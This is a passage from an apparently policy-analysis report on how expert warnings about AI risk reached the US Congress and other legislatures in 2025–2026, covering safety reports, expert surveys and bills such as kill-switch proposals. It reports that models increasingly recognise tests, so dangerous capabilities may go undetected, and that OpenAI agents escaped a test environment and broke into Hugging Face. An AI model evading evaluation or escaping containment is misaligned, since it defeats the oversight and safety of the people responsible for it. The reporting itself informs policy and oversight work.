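Members of the House Science Committee complained in 2023 that much AI safety research had never passed independent checks, and the report's looser rule on peer review is open to the same complaint. Bommasani explains that the writers choose sources by their originality, their impact and how openly they present their methods and limitations. Readers have to trust the writers' judgement more than with the IPCC, but the evidence is newer, which matters a great deal in this field. A United Nations panel estimated in 2026 that the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If the slower rate held, the tasks would become more than a thousand times longer in six years, the average gap between IPCC assessments.

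A panel seeking agreement can also leave out the worst possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range excluded the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica, because published research gave no firm basis for estimating the effect. Critics objected that policymakers needed to hear about it. Bommasani points out that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that published only findings everyone accepted might therefore tell legislators least about the dangers they had asked about.

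### What the 2026 edition treats as settled

Much of the evidence that the International AI Safety Report presents as established is about existing AI systems. Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. People also use it to commit fraud and to make sexual images of others without their consent, though there is no good data on how often. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

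Most of the open questions are about the future. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030. They don't know whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in computer security, or how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still protects against biological weapons. They judged that the systems then available could not permanently escape human control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

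The February edition of the International AI Safety Report used evidence from before December 2025, and some of it soon became outdated. The report said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. At the United Nations panel's rate of doubling, the length of those tasks would have reached roughly 80 to 170 minutes by October 2026. Legislators who quote the report on what AI cannot do should check that it is still true.

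The 2026 edition also covers fewer subjects than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. This was a reasonable way to save effort, but a subject's absence isn't evidence that experts consider it unimportant.

### How politicians have used it

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the report's first edition at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, when he warned of danger from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. His department renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the same time. However, the superintelligence bill that reached Parliament 19 months later came from a backbencher and did not have the government's support.

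Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and each connected it with his own government's priorities. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and help people adopt it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in India, which was about to host the next AI summit, linked safety to fair access to computing power and data for poorer countries. In the House of Lords, Lord Hunt had cited the Safety Report while arguing for a moratorium on superintelligence. Politicians can use the report for such different purposes partly because it contains no recommendations that would contradict any of them.

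Civil servants use the Safety Report as a reference. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the findings on a government website and names Liming Zhu as Australia's representative on the advisory panel. Such uses probably increase attention to AI risk and belief in it, but none of these examples shows a legislature passing a law because of the report. Bengio seems to accept that the report's role is to inform policymakers, who must decide how to act. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

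### A second panel with the same chair

The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, and to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its 40 members come from all regions of the world. The panel published a preliminary assessment in July 2026, and its first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027 (UN, 2026).

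Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because that would politicise its work on evidence. At a discussion later that month, participants saw the panel and the International AI Safety Report converging on a shared list of risks, including biological weapons, lost jobs and threats to people's autonomy. The two groups are not independent, however, because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the panel. The second report therefore adds less evidence than its number of authors suggests, just as signatures add less when experts copy each other.

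Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's value comes from its independence, and that it has not shown how it protects that independence from pressure. Politics may limit the panel's influence more than these doubts do. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* describes the United States opposing every multilateral initiative on governing AI, the day before the United Nations launched the dialogue that the panel informs.

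### What 272 experts worried about

A written synthesis doesn't measure how many experts hold each view, so researchers have turned to surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

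In one question, each expert chose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Only 26.8% of the experts chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, then disinformation with 22.1%.

The question let experts choose only three of the 24 risks, even if they thought all of them were serious. An opponent of regulation therefore couldn't fairly cite the results as proof that experts can't agree on what to fear. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk, but more than twice that share picked "weapons and cyberattacks". The categories also overlap, so an expert who feared that AI would help terrorists make a virus could have picked either "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities", which 21.6% chose.

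Other questions produced much more alarming estimates. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies did nothing new. The estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% if governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

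Saeri and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or severe damage to something like democracy or privacy. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. A legislator who heard "experts see a one-in-five chance of catastrophe" would probably imagine something much worse than a wave of cybercrime that caused $100 billion in losses.

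Adding up the risks would also be misleading. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one would be 85%. But one event, such as a war fought partly with AI, could cause several of them at once, and the researchers warn that their figures do not imply a high overall probability.

The experts agreed more on who should act. For nearly every risk, they assigned high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They did not assess which measures would work, and the researchers did not define "practical, affordable efforts", so the experts may have had different policies in mind. The results lend credibility to concern about AI risk in general but provide almost no evidence about whether any particular bill is viable.

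### Who counts as an expert

Saeri and colleagues accepted people with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They emailed 826 such people, and 163 took part. The other 109 participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional contacts. The researchers acknowledge that people who work on AI risk and volunteer to answer questions about it are likely to be more worried than other AI researchers. They also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

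For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) drew most of his sample from another population, authors at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. He recruited most of the safety researchers from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

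| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

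AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The first two rows show how much wording can matter. If the same people responded to both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. Advocates on either side could accurately quote these people as experts who support them.

The mix of experts matters as much. Field's whole sample averaged 3.13 on whether risks are overstated, slightly on the side of agreement. If he had weighted his three professional groups equally, the average would have been 2.80, on the side of disagreement. A governor or committee chair can therefore largely determine what "the experts" will conclude by choosing how many safety researchers to invite.

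These figures are rough. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and the safety researchers' averages all correspond to exact sevenths, so they probably come from seven people. But the gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is large, and it is unsurprising that people who chose a career in AI safety worry more about AI risk.

Field found that the least worried respondents also knew least about the theory of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being turned off. He suggests teaching these concepts more widely. That would help if ignorance makes people complacent, but it may be that people who are already worried read more about the subject. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning,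 so neither group is the obvious one to trust.

### Agreement about the present and disagreement about the future

Knowing what the experts disagree about would help legislators. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had made about AI. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and the rest neutral. They then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and looked for conflicting premises.

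The two sides disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers catastrophe almost certain, agree on the state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Questions of definition and value, such as what counts as a genuine relationship, mattered much more in the debate about AI companions.

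Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to infer some premises that speakers left unstated. But if the pattern holds more widely, it suggests a limit to what the Safety Report can do. The report is most authoritative on what AI systems do today, where the two sides already mostly agree. A better summary of present evidence may not change the mind of someone who believes that engineers will fix each problem as it appears.

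### Building consensus at NeurIPS

Bommasani thinks researchers should try to create agreement instead of only reporting it. He argues that AI has several ways of producing evidence, a few new ways of synthesising it and none of forming a consensus. He thinks the Safety Report should remain a synthesis because it already occupies more than a hundred people for many months. He also rejects the AI summits as too political. In 2023 the American vice president, Kamala Harris, called for attention to the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

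He proposes NeurIPS, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. It could begin with a standing working group, a special track for papers on points of dispute, and debates with surveys before and after. He suggests starting with narrow technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for a regulator to require, and whether computing power is a sensible way to decide which models a law covers. SB 53 uses computing power this way, but researchers disagree about how well it tracks danger.

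Bommasani answers two objections. Many researchers would say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, but he replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and has often widened its scope. Others would say that the field is too divided. He points out that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before years of work produced a consensus, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

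The second reply is convincing about tests, because better measurement helps both sides. It is less convincing about thresholds, because the right threshold also depends on how much compliance costs and how easily companies can evade the law, and few people at NeurIPS study either. The conference also relies heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest could address this, but legislators who already suspect experts' motives may want stronger assurances. The United Nations panel, formed after he wrote most of his argument, now has part of the role he had in mind.

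### Whether to wait for stronger evidence

In July 2025 twenty academics, including Bommasani, Li and the other two leaders of California's working group, proposed that governments base AI policy on evidence and use policy to produce more of it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms after it, make large companies disclose their safety practices and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also favoured defences that would be useful regardless of AI, such as better computer security.

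In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already criticised calls for a high standard of evidence. They warned that such a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used the same language to delay regulation. The twenty academics also acknowledge this history. Both groups want laws that would make more information about AI available, so they disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is still poor.

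Suppose a rule would cost $5 billion and halve the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of an accident without it is above 10%. A legislator who insists on evidence that an accident is more likely than not would reject the rule even if the chance were 40%, when it would prevent $20 billion of expected damage. But waiting can be sensible if better evidence will arrive soon and the rule would be hard to repeal.

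One compromise is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. A legislature could decide now that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability in testing, its developer must add specified safeguards. LeCun could accept such a law because he doesn't expect any model to meet the condition for a long time, and Yampolskiy could accept it as better than nothing. But the law would depend on tests that work, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the tests might fail to trigger the safeguards when they were most needed.

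### The case against deferring to technologists

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thinks governments already listen too much to technical experts like himself. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), he pointed out that 22 of the 26 members of the White House's advisory committee on AI were technologists, computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. He argued that such people understand how AI models work but have no special knowledge of copyright, labour markets or schools.

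His main example is a federal task force on giving researchers access to computing power. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report was mostly about how to build and run the service, with two paragraphs on whether a shortage of computing power was really keeping people out of AI research. He considered that a question for economists, and thought the evidence mostly pointed to "no". That part of his argument is much weaker now for the most advanced systems, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, although most researchers don't need to build one.

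Mittelsteadt concedes that governments need more technical staff, and cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov in 2013 as an example of what happens without them. He wants to add other experts while keeping the technologists. The Safety Report already partly does this, since its senior advisers include an economist, a lawyer and a former member of the European Parliament, so his criticism applies more to a letter signed only by AI researchers.

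A stronger objection is that even a perfectly balanced panel has no special authority over how much risk a society should accept. Saeri and colleagues met a version of this problem when their experts disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for harm caused by other people's AI systems. They concluded that more data would not settle the question, because the answer depends on how one thinks about blame. Legislators have a better claim than AI researchers to decide such questions, but they still need researchers to tell them how likely the harm is.

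## The US Congress and the expert warnings of 2026

In spring 2026 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives invited company executives and academics to a roundtable on AI and American power. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether any of them believed that the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He was asking them whether the risk was credible, and SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* suggests that their answers were mixed.

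Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, did not think AI was "going to kill us", but he wanted the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research" because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the members that constituents expected them, not companies, to provide protection.

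Atkinson's answer was probably the most useful to a legislator. He rejected the danger but supported a remedy that the most worried researchers also want. If Crane had counted only how many panellists feared destruction, he would have classed Atkinson as an opponent and missed the agreement on research.

The members themselves raised scattered concerns about government data in chatbots, pornographic images of real people, AI that might refuse military orders, and energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put "common sense guardrails" in place.

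### Where Congress gets technical advice

Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, says congressional staff keep telling him that their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given them no other direction. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes where such staff can get help. AI companies offer briefings, which naturally suit their own interests. Fellowships place technologists in members' offices, sometimes with money from donors who have their own views on AI. Hammond's foundation trains conservative staff and takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

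Committees also call witnesses, and the majority party chooses most of them. Some testify repeatedly. Beall, for example, had spoken at an earlier House hearing on competition with China, alongside Jack Clark of Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

Until 1995 Congress could get advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment. In 23 years the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks legislators need an intermediary like this to help them understand "what they're not being told".

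The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, although Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI. A team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took on part of the old office's work in 2019. The team has more than 100 staff, and Kosar calls it "better than nothing". Hammond's colleague Zach Graves estimates that a true replacement would cost closer to $100 million a year.

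The two parties also draw on research to different degrees. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, traced the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cited. Democratic-controlled committees cited substantially more science than Republican-controlled ones, and only about 5% of the papers appeared in documents from both sides. Members may cite some papers only to justify decisions they have already made, so the gap doesn't prove that Republicans ignore experts. In Lee's survey, officials in both parties moved towards the experts' findings. But Hammond says technical talent is scarce throughout Congress and "especially on the right", so a Republican member may have fewer people who can explain what an AI researcher means.

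### A resignation, an essay and a briefing

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Coxon was far less famous than Hinton, but his warning may have affected the Senate more directly. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say it was a large part of why three senators began working on a safety bill. The senators were Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Representative Ted Lieu responded to the resignation by renewing his call for a "kill switch", a way for people to shut an AI system down. But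 OpenAI had disclosed a serious hacking incident seven weeks before the resignation, so the resignation may have triggered the Senate talks without being their main cause.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that asked AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but did not make the promise. Amodei addressed his request mainly to other companies. Three days earlier, OpenAI had emailed the offices of members of Congress and urged them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation".

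President Trump rejected these warnings on 14 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and that he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Trump thus disbelieved the industry leaders because they were speaking against their own interest. Four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the companies, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

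Hinton came to the Capitol on 16 September. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited him to brief members of both parties in private, together with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the hacking incident (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. Afterwards he told reporters, "We need to slow down" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). His remarks did not help legislators choose between bills.

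Only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, attended the briefing, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). An invitation from one of the Senate's best-known left-wing members may have put other Republicans off, whatever they thought of Hinton. Nobody kept a transcript because this was a briefing, not a formal hearing. Members could ask basic questions without embarrassment, but colleagues who stayed away can't read the answers.

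Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports that Sanders said he sensed growing urgency among members of Congress. He continued to cite experts in support of his proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligence. In December he told the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say this technology cannot be controlled, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Amodei, one of the most prominent people to give a warning, had made a much smaller request, for a slower pace.

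### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hacking incident is a competing explanation for this attention. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident (dates from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). On the same day, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on the most advanced AI models.

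Both bills therefore came seven weeks before the September warnings. The break-in can't explain most of the FRONTIER Act's content either, because the bill grew out of a nearly 270-page draft that its sponsors had released in early June. The break-in is more likely to have prompted the Kill Switch Act, though two days is very little time to write a bill and find a sponsor from the other party. Lieu had signed the 2023 extinction statement and may have had some of the text ready.

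Legislators cited the break-in as a major reason to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme for assessing AI systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat to computer networks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the incident when they announced a bill on tracking AI agents. Hawley also opened an inquiry and sent Altman 16 questions about the break-in.

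A legislator who suspects that AI experts want money or influence can still believe OpenAI when it admits that its agents attacked another company. The break-in showed that agents could escape a test and do damage outside it, which members could understand without relying on anyone's forecast. It is not evidence that AI will kill everyone.

Solender also found that the "doomsday warnings" had revived existing bills, so the two causes are hard to separate. Hinton called the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and used it to make his warning more concrete. In August the Institute for Law & AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies held an event on the incident, where Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the opening speech, according to LawAI (2026). Hugging Face's policy manager explained the technical side, and panellist Mackenzie Arnold called for compulsory incident reports and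 a government power to investigate. The break-in probably made the experts easier to believe, and some of them then suggested responses to legislators.

Expert warnings helped less with drafting, where a lawyer's close reading of the definitions would have been more useful than another Nobel laureate's signature. The Kill Switch Act covers AI systems that companies offer to others, and incidents that happen outside "structured testing". The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill that followed might not have covered it.

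### From a research centre to a power to suspend

Obernolte's public position on AI moved a long way between 2023 and 2026. He signed the 2023 House letter that criticised AI safety research, and in 2024 he backed a bill for a federal research centre with no power to regulate. His 2026 bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new senior official would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". The public record doesn't show what changed his mind, but AI changed a great deal between the two bills.

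Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The group accepted the danger but doubted the remedy, the reverse of Atkinson's position.

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill, which current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and would create a government department that must approve every advanced model before release. The employees risked annoying their employers, and unlike the signatories of 2023, they backed a specific bill. Even with their support, a ban remained unlikely in a Republican-controlled Congress.

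| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous development | Trahan is rewriting it, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make developers keep the ability to shut systems down, and let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown | In committee |
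| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that the company controls | A Republican senator blocked a quick vote in September |
| Bill on assessing AI systems | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI | Its sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Senate safety draft | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws | Talks stalled in September |
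| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI | Introduced, with little chance in this Congress |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) gives details of the Senate draft. Other members have proposed further bills. *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one of these, a plan by three Democratic senators for managing AI risk.

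Kennedy had the quickest plan, which was to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but fails if a single senator objects. He made the request on 16 September, the day of Hinton's briefing. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill would be "impossible" before the November elections. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the subject first.

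Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Paul's offer resembles the tactical use of research that Weiss described, but his question about doctors was fair. Even if Hinton had persuaded every senator that AI is dangerous, they would not have learned from that which software the bill would cover.

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary, so no court or agency can enforce it.

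The accord includes the outside checks that Amodei had promised and that the FRONTIER Act would require, but it omits what the companies had most reason to fear, an official with the power to stop them. Trump could sign it without accepting the experts' account of the danger, which he had called a hoax two weeks earlier. The warnings probably made some response necessary, and the White House chose the one that burdened the industry least.

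In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar had already said that their talks were at a standstill. The article appeared early on the day the accord was signed, so the accord is very unlikely to have caused the standstill. Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the bill.

In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that three federal agencies then published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when training and testing AI agents, such as keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach.

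Officials also used existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Such an inquiry can uncover facts that neither a company's critics nor its own experts would publish, but it is limited to violations of existing law and creates no new duties for AI developers.

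### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The question combined the two subjects, so many of these voters may have been thinking of electricity bills and building sites. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

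By early December Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for frontier AI. WPXI found no clear agreement on which ideas a final bill should contain. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before then. If it isn't, he will be better placed to promote it in the next Congress, because in November House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post.

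More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose three chairs include Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry, government and intelligence what went wrong, and to tell the rest of Congress. Members would then get technical advice from colleagues, and Zelizer's experiments suggest they often follow such advice. The contacts may include the company responsible for the malfunction, so the caucus will need other experts to check the company's account.

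Democratic committee chairs will also be able to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists dozens of promised inquiries into technology, but many concern chip sales, surveillance or children's data rather than the loss of control that Hinton and Coxon warned about.

### Who may regulate AI

A bill passes much more easily with the support of party leaders, who decide what comes to a vote. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that AI legislation could not be rushed, and the House left for a six-week recess. In the Senate, the talks failed even though Thune took part in them.

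The elections changed the leaders but not the number of votes needed to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him will take two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats will need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Experts who are popular with Democrats can add few votes unless they also persuade Republicans.

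The parties disagree most stubbornly about whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the administration's measures is a statute.

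The administration has opposed Republicans on this too. In February it wrote to a leader of the Utah senate that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill failed after a state House committee had approved it without dissent. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one. He was also one of 203 state lawmakers who objected to the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, described in Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

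As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. California covers these subjects in SB 53 and in two laws on independent checks that it added in September. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. She may proceed without Obernolte, in which case the bill would lose its Republican author.

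Blair Levin, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, had predicted this deadlock in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). He expected House Democrats to reject a bill that broadly overrides state laws and Trump to reject one that leaves them in place. Another panellist, Evan Swarztrauber, thought a compromise limited to safety testing might survive.

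More agreement on the danger would not break the deadlock. On 1 December, Fiefia debated preemption in Washington with a privacy advocate and the head of a technology trade group. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that all three wanted greater oversight of AI but disagreed about whether Congress or the states should provide it.

Evidence could settle part of that argument. The trade group claims that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure comes from the group's economist and rests on his assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Independent economists could check those assumptions, but another warning from AI researchers would not help test them.

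### Committees, lobbyists and China

John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, proposed a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on AI. Cruz replied that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, and two incoming Democratic chairs did not commit to supporting the proposal. In the House, some future chairs were lobbying against a similar plan to protect their own authority. Under the existing system, even if an expert convinces one chair, three other committees may also claim authority over the bill.

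Lawmakers have consulted experts together before without solving this problem. Senate Democrats formed a working group in 2023 and brought in technology leaders from across the country. The group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards over three years. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Hickenlooper said in November.

Lobbying affected the remedies more than the warnings. In October Anthropic privately gave a few congressional offices a draft bill. It would have required outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could have asked a court to block a model only if there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that it would kill or badly injure over 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The bill would have overridden SB 53, which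 Anthropic had supported in 2025.

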